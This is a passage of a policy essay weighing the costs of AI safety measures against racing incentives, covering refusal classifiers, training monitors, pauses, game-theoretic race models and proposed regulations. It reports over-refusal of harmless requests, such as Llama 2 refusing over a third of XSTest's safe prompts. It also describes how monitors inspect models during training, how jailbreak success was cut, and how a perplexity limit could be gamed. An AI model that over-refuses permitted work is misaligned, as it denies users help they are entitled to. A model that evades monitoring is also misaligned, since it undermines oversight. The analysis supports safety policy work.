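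Other researchers found ways to avoid most of this loss. *STAR-1* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples with reasoning about safety rules improved safety by an average of 40% and reduced reasoning ability by an average of 1.1%. Yihao Xue and Baharan Mirzasoleiman (2025) reported no loss of reasoning ability when they used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Shang and colleagues cite two methods from 2026. One reduces the loss by correcting the model on its own answers, and the other reduces it further by correcting only the tokens that matter for safety.

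SafeLM did far worse on general tests than a student distilled from it, which suggests that safety pretraining carries a heavier tax. But part of the gap may come from SafeLM having had less training, since the student began as SmolLM2, which had trained on about 11 trillion tokens. A fair comparison needs two models that differ only in their safety data. For a frontier model, this would mean paying for the large run twice, so a developer is more likely to measure the tax on small models and extrapolate.

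### Harmless requests that a model refuses

Over-refusal means rejecting harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (2023), a test by Paul Röttger and colleagues, includes 250 safe requests of this kind, such as how to "kill" (stop) a running Python program. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright.

Customers rarely send requests that are so easy to misread, so the commercial cost depends on how often ordinary requests are refused. Anthropic measured this for its constitutional classifiers, which it trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first deployable version cut the success rate of jailbreaks in an automated test from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for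 the version it described in January 2026. At 100 million requests a day, extra refusals would fall from 380,000 a day to 50,000.

The average refusal rate doesn't show which users are refused most often. If all 50,000 refusals fell on biologists who sent 1% of the requests, one in twenty of their requests would be refused. A drug company might cancel its contract over that, even though the overall rate looks negligible. A developer should therefore also measure refusals separately for the professions closest to each forbidden subject.

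### Computing power for safeguards

The first version of the classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% in the January 2026 version by checking every exchange cheaply, using the model's own internal activity, and sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. For illustration, suppose the cheap check adds 0.5% and flags 2% of exchanges, and that the larger classifier would add 23.7% if it read everything. The total is then

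0.5% + 0.02 × 23.7% ≈ 1%

Monitoring a model during development takes extra compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the amount at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the compute used to run a model rather than update its parameters), though this varies widely between workloads. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to increasingly compute-intensive automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and tests with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, OpenAI requires it whenever the model uses tools.

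This cost may fall too, since Anthropic's classifiers became far cheaper within a year. But an agent can spend hours on a task and call many tools, so its monitor has much more to process than a chat filter.

OpenAI's estimate of a 20% increase in compute covers only the inference that the company monitors. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total compute this is, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, which also reports that the company will not pass the cost on to customers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* overstates the increase when it predicts that 20% more compute during development will squeeze margins and make it harder for new companies to build frontier models.

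If monitored inference made up 30% of OpenAI's computation, the total would rise by 6%. The overhead can also be expressed as time. If effective compute doubles every four months, the company needs

4 × log₂(1.06) ≈ 0.34 months

or about ten days, to make up the difference. If OpenAI monitored everything, the lag would be about a month. As long as the overhead stays at the same percentage, the lag stays constant and the company does not fall further behind with each model.

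The transition was probably harder for OpenAI than the running cost. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it paused frontier-model inference in research clusters for every run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then had to decide whether each workload could safely resume. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure environments. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total.

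### Engineers who stop working on the next model

Anthropic has reassigned dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mostly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams. More than 100 others are now following them, including senior technical leads, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

Anthropic would have paid these people anyway, so it mainly loses the work they would have done on the next model. Outsiders cannot estimate this loss without knowing the size of the teams. Losing 100 researchers would badly slow a project that had 400 but might hardly affect one that had 2,000, unless the 100 included the people who knew how to fix a failing run.

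Some of the new work is permanent. Mathur reports that Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own, which its engineers will then have to maintain. Before using each significant algorithmic advance in training, the company also assesses whether the advance is safe and allows monitoring. If an advance made the model cheaper to train but its reasoning unreadable, Anthropic might have to give up the saving.

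### The price of six weeks

Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is the easiest loss to measure. Amodei called it very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead and about an eighth of a one-year lead.

The delay can also be priced in capability. A model's task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. If horizons double every four months, a rival that does not stop improves during six weeks (1.38 months) by a factor of

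2^(1.38/4) ≈ 1.27

In six weeks, the rival's model would go from ten-hour tasks to 12.7-hour tasks. The best score on the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, has risen by about 15 points a year. At that pace, the rival would gain 1.7 points in the same six weeks.

| Assumption | Growth in rival's lead, task horizon | Growth in rival's lead, index points |
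|---|---|---|
| The delaying company makes no progress | 1.27× | 1.7 |
| It keeps half its normal progress | 1.13× | 0.9 |
| It makes no progress, and the rival moves twice as fast as the trend | 1.61× | 3.5 |

These figures assume that both companies start at the same level, that progress is smooth and that the rival does not pause, but OpenAI had lost weeks to its own pauses. The gap would also appear later than the delay, when Anthropic would otherwise have finished the new model.

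The second row is probably closer to Anthropic's case than the first. マイナビニュース's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale internal research is continuing. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expects this to make up for some of the delay, but far from all of it. If researchers find a better training method in December, a model whose training starts in January can use it, while one started in November would have been harder to change. But small experiments cannot replace the large run, and the table's figure of one half is only a guess.

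A company can also keep using its computers during a pause. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time and hardware for post-training, as it might have done anyway. If so, it would lose very little by the delay. Another reader replied that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to race ahead. A third pointed out separately that the delay was only one of several sacrifices, which included moving researchers to safety work.

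A company that slows down may also lose less of its lead over followers than the length of the delay, because followers learn from its models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. They learn partly through distillation, which here means training on the output of American models, so when an American company releases a model late, they also get its output late. This effect does little to protect Anthropic against a rival such as OpenAI, which doesn't depend on Anthropic's models in the same way. It is also slow, since followers can keep learning from the models already on sale.

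Lost revenue is harder to estimate. If a company's revenue doubles every year and the delay sets back all of that growth by six weeks, revenue at any later date is about 8% lower than it would have been. The real loss could be smaller, because existing models keep selling, or larger if customers move to a rival and stay there.

Past delays offer only rough evidence of the commercial cost. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that holding back the first Claude for roughly six months had "real commercial consequences", because Anthropic arguably could have had ChatGPT's success. He also wrote, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that withholding Mythos from February to June probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Both are his own judgements, and a chief executive has reason to emphasise such sacrifices. Anthropic's prospectus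 is better evidence because it is a legal document. In it, the company warned that safety measures could slow its gains in capability relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

### What a company may get back

Avoiding an incident saves the cost of investigating it. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts put the computing cost of OpenAI's investigation into the Hugging Face attack at $4 million to $15 million, though the actual total is unknown. If a safeguard reduced the yearly chance of such an attack by ten percentage points, it would save an average of $400,000 to $1.5 million a year in investigation costs, which would not be enough to pay for a large safety programme.

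The disruption afterwards probably cost more. OpenAI paused training and rebuilt its research environments while people were trying to use them. However, not all of this expense was due to the attack. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it, and Astra's cyber abilities would have required stronger protection in any case.

Early fixes can also cost less than late ones. OpenAI hopes to rerun RL for GPT-6.1 Astra from the same base model, a repeat that better tasks and graders might have made unnecessary. A flaw in the pretraining data could force a developer to repeat pretraining as well. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering the text beforehand used less than 1% of a run's compute. But a developer pays for early measures on every model, including those that would never have had the problem, so the saving depends on how often the problem occurs.

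Safety can also help a company recruit. In his November essay, Amodei writes that many of the people Anthropic has hired joined because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. He gives no figures for either claim, and recruits have a reason to praise their new employer's values. The claim about recruitment is still plausible, because skilled researchers can choose between several rich companies and some care a great deal about safety.

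Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on 30 November, the day it announced the delay, but one day's price does not show why they rose. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the stock had already risen about 11% on the previous trading day. MSCI was about to add Anthropic to one of its stock indexes, so funds that track the index had to buy the shares. Several banks had also just begun recommending the stock, and an earlier fall below the issue price had attracted bargain hunters, according to 中财网's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026). The wider market helped only slightly, with the Nasdaq Composite up 1.45% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

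Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October prospectus. Investors also reacted to other parts of Amodei's essay. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day after his remarks on replacing outside software drew attention, according to マイナビニュース. Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day* reports that Anthropic's own shares kept rising that week, reaching $123.20, with investors expecting the company to join another index. At most, this shows that the six-week delay did not worry investors enough to outweigh everything else affecting the share price.

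### Paying once or with every model

A company's position depends more on whether a delay recurs than on how long it is at first. A single six-week delay leaves the company six weeks behind. If it normally starts a new model every 26 weeks but each one takes six weeks longer, it is 24 weeks behind after four models, almost a full generation.

| Measure | Mostly paid once | Paid again with each model or in daily use |
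|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Building the filter and cleaning the existing text | Cleaning new text |
| Classifiers | Design and training examples | Running them, updating them and refusing some harmless requests |
| Monitoring | Building the system and moving workloads | About 20% of the monitored inference, on OpenAI's estimate |
| Security | Restricted clusters and the backlog of known flaws | New flaws, and slower work inside the clusters |
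| Testing | Writing the first tests | Running and renewing them, and waiting for results |

Anthropic's 14-day wait also recurs with each new model, but the total delay is not simply the sum of the waits. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) applied the rule to a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Waiting 14 days after each new AI model delayed superintelligence by 37 days in total, and waiting 60 days delayed it by 126. The delays are this short because the previous AI model stays in use and is only slightly weaker. If Anthropic alone followed the 14-day rule, it might therefore reach superintelligence about five weeks after an otherwise identical rival. This result comes from a single forecasting model, whose assumptions about how much AI speeds up research are very uncertain.

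A smaller developer can afford costs that grow with its own use of computing, because a classifier that adds 1% to a large company's computing bill adds about 1% to a small company's too. Fixed costs are harder for a small company to meet. A $20 million security programme takes 2% of a $1 billion budget but 40% of a $50 million one, and a company with 60 engineers doesn't have enough staff for a safety team of 100. A six-week delay would also use up about 12% of a start-up's cash if it had enough for a year. Tech Trenches similarly complains that Amodei's proposed rules would cost a developer trying to reach the frontier as much as they cost Anthropic, even though that developer has a fraction of the money.

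Small developers can save money by reusing other people's work. Shang and colleagues consider safety pretraining too expensive to repeat for every model, but a small developer could use their distillation method to transfer safety from a published model to its own. It can also adopt a published data filter, restrict which tools its model can use and run a modest set of tests. It cannot skip testing, because another company's results do not show how its own model behaves.

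Under conditional ordering, a small developer may not need the most expensive protections, because most small developers' models are well below the thresholds that require them. A small developer that wanted to train a model beyond such a threshold would need the same defences against theft as Anthropic, because its weights would be just as dangerous if stolen. If it couldn't pay for those defences, it could still build and sell models below the threshold.

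## Competition between developers and rules that would bind them all

A company that accepts these costs may still do little for public safety if a rival trains the dangerous model instead. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each start a risky training run now or wait until they have better safeguards. If only one goes ahead, it earns 10 and the other earns 2. If they move at the same time, early or late, each earns 6. A disaster costs each of them 20, whoever causes it. Its probability is negligible if both wait, 15% if one goes ahead and 20% if both do. A developer that goes ahead alone can therefore expect 10 − 0.15 × 20 = 7. The expected payoffs, with A's first, are:

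| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 6, 6 | −1, 7 |
| A goes ahead | 7, −1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by going ahead, whether B waits (7 instead of 6) or goes ahead (2 instead of −1). B faces the same choice, so both go ahead and get 2 each, although each would get 6 if both waited. If A alone waits, the risk falls only from 20% to 15%, and A gets 3 points less.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a richer model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its system is safe with probability s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between teams.

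Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worthwhile only if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e falls to 0.4, the chance falls to 50%. With e at 0.4, a lead of 0.4 would allow full precautions.

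Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can judge how much safety to cut to catch up, but without that knowledge it may cut safety and gain nothing. Pachocki accepted this kind of risk when OpenAI published its perplexity figures, which he admits give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

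### What would make waiting stable

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield suggested ways to change such incentives in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In the game above, their suggestions amount to raising the reward for waiting together (6), reducing the loss from waiting alone (−1), reducing the gain from going ahead alone (7) or making a race worse for everyone in it (2). Developers also need reasons to trust one another.

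Liability lowers the payoff from going ahead. Suppose a court makes the developer that causes a disaster pay damages D, and each is equally likely to be the cause if both go ahead. If B waits, A gets 7 − 0.15D from going ahead and 6 from waiting, so A prefers to wait if D exceeds 6.7. If B goes ahead, A prefers to wait only if D exceeds 30. Between those values, each developer prefers to do whatever the other does. If D is 10, for example, A should wait only if it is more than 80% sure that B will wait.

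Liability also stops deterring a company once the damages exceed what it can pay, and a large enough catastrophe may leave nobody to sue.

Verification can give A the confidence it needs, even without liability. Suppose both are waiting, and each will go ahead if it catches the other cheating. If the chance of catching a cheat in time is v, cheating is worth 7(1 − v) + 2v, which falls below 6 once v exceeds 20%. Inspection has to be better when the prize is bigger. If going ahead alone earned 30 instead of 10, v would have to exceed 84%.

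A large lead helps because a developer a year ahead can wait two months and still be first. However, the developer can use up its lead only once, and the lead helps only if the developer who holds it is the careful one.

### Staying at the frontier to influence it

Anthropic has responded to the race by taking part in it, with a strategy Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". In his account, a leading company publishes its safety methods, informs the public about risks and attracts people who care about responsible practices, which leads its rivals to copy it. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

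There is some evidence that one developer's safety commitments can influence others. After Anthropic adopted the first policy with capability thresholds, other developers wrote similar ones, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators. But METR had introduced the idea of such policies, and governments also pressed companies to adopt them, so Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain why the policies spread.

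Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. thezvi replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and drawing others into both. He argues that this is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate. He also cites Amodei's concession that a company can influence others without leading.

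Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to ask for evidence that its influence on safety outweighs its contribution to speed, though it doesn't make the company's argument wrong. Nobody has measured the two against each other. The argument is strongest when Anthropic uses its position to support rules that would also restrain it.

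### Pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed such a rule in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under it, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the others, which pause related work. The developers study the ability, put precautions in place and resume only after meeting stated safety thresholds. Only public pressure enforces the weakest version of the rule. In stronger versions, the developers sign an agreement, submit to the same auditor or obey a law.

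If every developer must pause when one of them finds a danger, a company gains much less by ignoring a danger that a careful rival has found. But developers then have a reason to test weakly, because failing a test stops their own work. A company that is behind might instead want to report a failure, since that would halt the leaders too. A common auditor with its own tests would reduce both problems. The pause also begins only after someone has trained the dangerous model, so mitigation comes before the next increase in scale but after the one that produced the dangerous ability.

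The agreement might also be illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors that jointly delay their products may be restricting supply. A safety motive is an uncertain defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding because such bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. Separate commitments to an independent auditor carry less legal risk, though a court might still find an agreement behind them. US law generally lets companies lobby together for a rule, so a pause required by statute would be much safer for them legally.

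The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could make each company's conduct more visible, but a company that ignored them would face no legal penalty, so the accord hardly changes the companies' incentives.

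### OpenAI's proposed limits

The common limit Pachocki proposed on 22 November 2026 would apply to the models themselves. Developers would agree on a level, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The industry would then set the next limit. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should begin, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

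This would apply conditional ordering to the whole industry. A limit on loss has a practical advantage over a limit on abilities, because developers can forecast loss fairly well before a training run and could avoid starting a run that would cross the limit.

The measure is easy to manipulate, though. Suppose the limit is a log-perplexity of 0.70 and a developer has a model at 0.68. The developer could move 2% of the probability in every prediction to a token that never occurs. The measured loss would rise by −ln(0.98), or about 0.02, to the permitted 0.70, but the model's most likely token would stay the same. An auditor could discover this with access to the weights, but not from the reported figure alone. Infocom, citing TechCrunch, notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code.

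Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, accepts that perplexity scores would be easy to sabotage deliberately, but thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most other measures. He also warns that because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, they would appear closer to a fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that this was simple to adjust for.

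Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, objects that a limit on pretraining leaves post-training unrestricted. He adds that companies would keep developing better algorithms while they waited, so progress could jump when the limit rose or if someone stole the algorithms. He prefers caps on computing power or a required delay before deployment. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could cover post-training, but he has not said how.

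On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a broader company proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes its two principles. The first is that there should be evolving limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence can become, since even a perfectly aligned system might slip beyond human control. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The conditions for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the model.

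Altman called this "a high-level idea", and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. If the developers set the thresholds themselves, they could choose ones they expected to pass easily. OpenAI does have a reason to want common rules. It says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

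OpenAI had already suggested an institution that might run such a scheme. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, calls for a mechanism to link national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reporting. In July, Altman proposed an international body and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, aviation rules and financial standards as models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which called enforcement the open question. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that he and Pachocki wanted this body to be able to slow frontier development if needed. An AI inspector could count chips much as nuclear inspectors count and weigh material, but would need access inside the company to check a perplexity score.

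### What the law requires before or during training

Existing laws go some way towards regulating training, but mostly by making developers assess and disclose risks.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. Signatories to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice also commit to evaluating the model at trigger points set in advance, such as amounts of training computation, and to continuing development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable under criteria they write themselves. The code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still show that it meets the Act's duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

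California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how they secure unreleased weights and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and they must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to meet any particular safety standard before a training run. If a developer commits in its framework to stop training under certain conditions and then doesn't, the state can seek a penalty, but only up to $1 million per violation, and the developer can amend the framework.

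New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires published frameworks and incident reports. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported while the risks were less clear. He argues that governments now need binding rules.

A company can also keep the document it writes to comply with the law separate from the policy that guides its decisions. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is lawful, but anyone judging the company has to find out which document governs a training run.

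### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026, Amodei wanted US law to treat AI models somewhat like aircraft, with mandatory tests and a government power to block or reverse a release. His November proposal extends that power to earlier stages. According to マイナビニュース, it has five parts:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers assess risks before training a new frontier model, before using it internally and before releasing it. They also disclose serious incidents.
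2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or approved third party examines the model, and the authorities can stop its training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts get access similar to an employee's so they can check how the company's safety measures work in practice.
4. **A waiting period.** A substantially more capable model may not help improve its successors for about 60 to 90 days, and the responsible agency can extend this.
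5. **Standards that rise with capability.** The authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that lacks the safety and security required for its level of ability.

The fifth principle would make conditional ordering a legal duty. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei also considered limiting the computing power companies devote to capabilities, but preferred standards with thresholds set by a regulator. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies that comply with federal law to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care.

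The waiting period needs a definition of "substantially more capable". If the trigger were a 20% improvement over the previous model, four successive updates of 15% would avoid the waiting period and still improve the model by about 75%. Comparing each update with the last model that completed the waiting period would close this loophole. The exception for safety work creates another loophole, as it does in Anthropic's own 14-day rule.

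Embedded evaluators could help find such evasions. According to UA.News, Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who work alongside a bank's staff. thezvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators less access than promised partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission may also hesitate to offend it. A law could guarantee their access and let them report directly to an agency that can stop a run.

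Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, who calls that agency the plan's single point of failure. He argues that leading companies with many lawyers would write rules that kept newcomers out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control over its own regulation.

These critics gained some support in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked. An Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise the text, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies, according to UA.News, that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public.

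Companies can also influence the rules by opposing them. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives had led lobbying through Leading the Future, a political action committee that favours industry-friendly policies, and that Brockman had been its biggest donor. In his June essay, Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and proposes limiting the power to block releases to four kinds of risk. Publishing the reasons for each decision and granting a right of appeal would help, but no design can rule out capture.

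Others think the principles are too weak. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. It is unclear whether either kind of legislation will pass. Stanton expects more interest once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump has opposed broad restrictions (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

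### Rules that are easier to check

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers rules that depend less on a regulator's judgement. One option would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. The publication requirement would remove much of the incentive to disguise capability work as safety research, since competitors would benefit from it too. Auditors inside the companies would check the allocation.

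These shares apply equally to every company, which makes them harder to use against a disfavoured one, but they slow both safe and dangerous work. Companies might generate training data in advance or learn from customers' use of their models, and the AI Futures Project would also forbid the second of these.

The AI Futures Project prefers a limit on risk in principle. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, for example an average of about 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. The project calls this enormously high, but its example assumes the risk would be 75% without regulation. Such estimates would be easy to dispute and hard to audit, and assessors would face pressure from the companies they judged.

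| Proposal | What triggers it | Who checks | Main route for evasion or capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | A model fails a test for dangerous abilities | Developers, a shared auditor or the state | Weak tests; developers that don't take part |
| Pachocki's common limit | Perplexity and other measures reach an agreed level | Not settled | Manipulated scores; gains from post-training |
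| Altman and Brockman's limits | A model is about to pass a capability threshold | Not settled | Lenient thresholds set by the industry |
| Amodei's waiting period | A substantially more capable model finishes training | A government agency | Many small updates; misuse of the safety exception |
| Amodei's capability standards | A model reaches a named level of ability | An agency or licensed auditors | Misleading reports; influence over the regulator |
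| AI Futures Project's computing shares | Always in force | Auditors inside the companies | Training data prepared in advance |

The computing shares are the easiest to verify, but Amodei's capability standards come closest to requiring specific mitigations before specific increases in scale. A government could use both, keeping a simple limit on computing power in force while it developed reliable standards.

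### What about China?

Rules that bind only American companies leave Chinese developers free to continue, so the United States would be the only player in the game that waits. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The usual reply is that the United States has enough of a lead to slow down for a while. The AI Futures Project estimates the lead at four to eight months, but says China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress depends on American models and algorithms. If Chinese developers came close, the United States could speed up again. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei assumes, and Amodei supports export controls to preserve that lead.

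If China can steal the weights of an American model soon after training, racing faster gives the United States little lasting advantage. Slowing down while improving security could even lengthen its lead over China at the most dangerous levels of ability. But this works only if companies improve their security and don't leave a store of better algorithms for someone to steal.

These estimates support a slowdown of months, perhaps a year, but they are too uncertain for a government to plan on using all of that time. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades. That would require the United States and China to verify each other's computing, including undeclared data centres. In September the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is useful for preventing misunderstandings, but neither can use it to check whether the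 other has paused.
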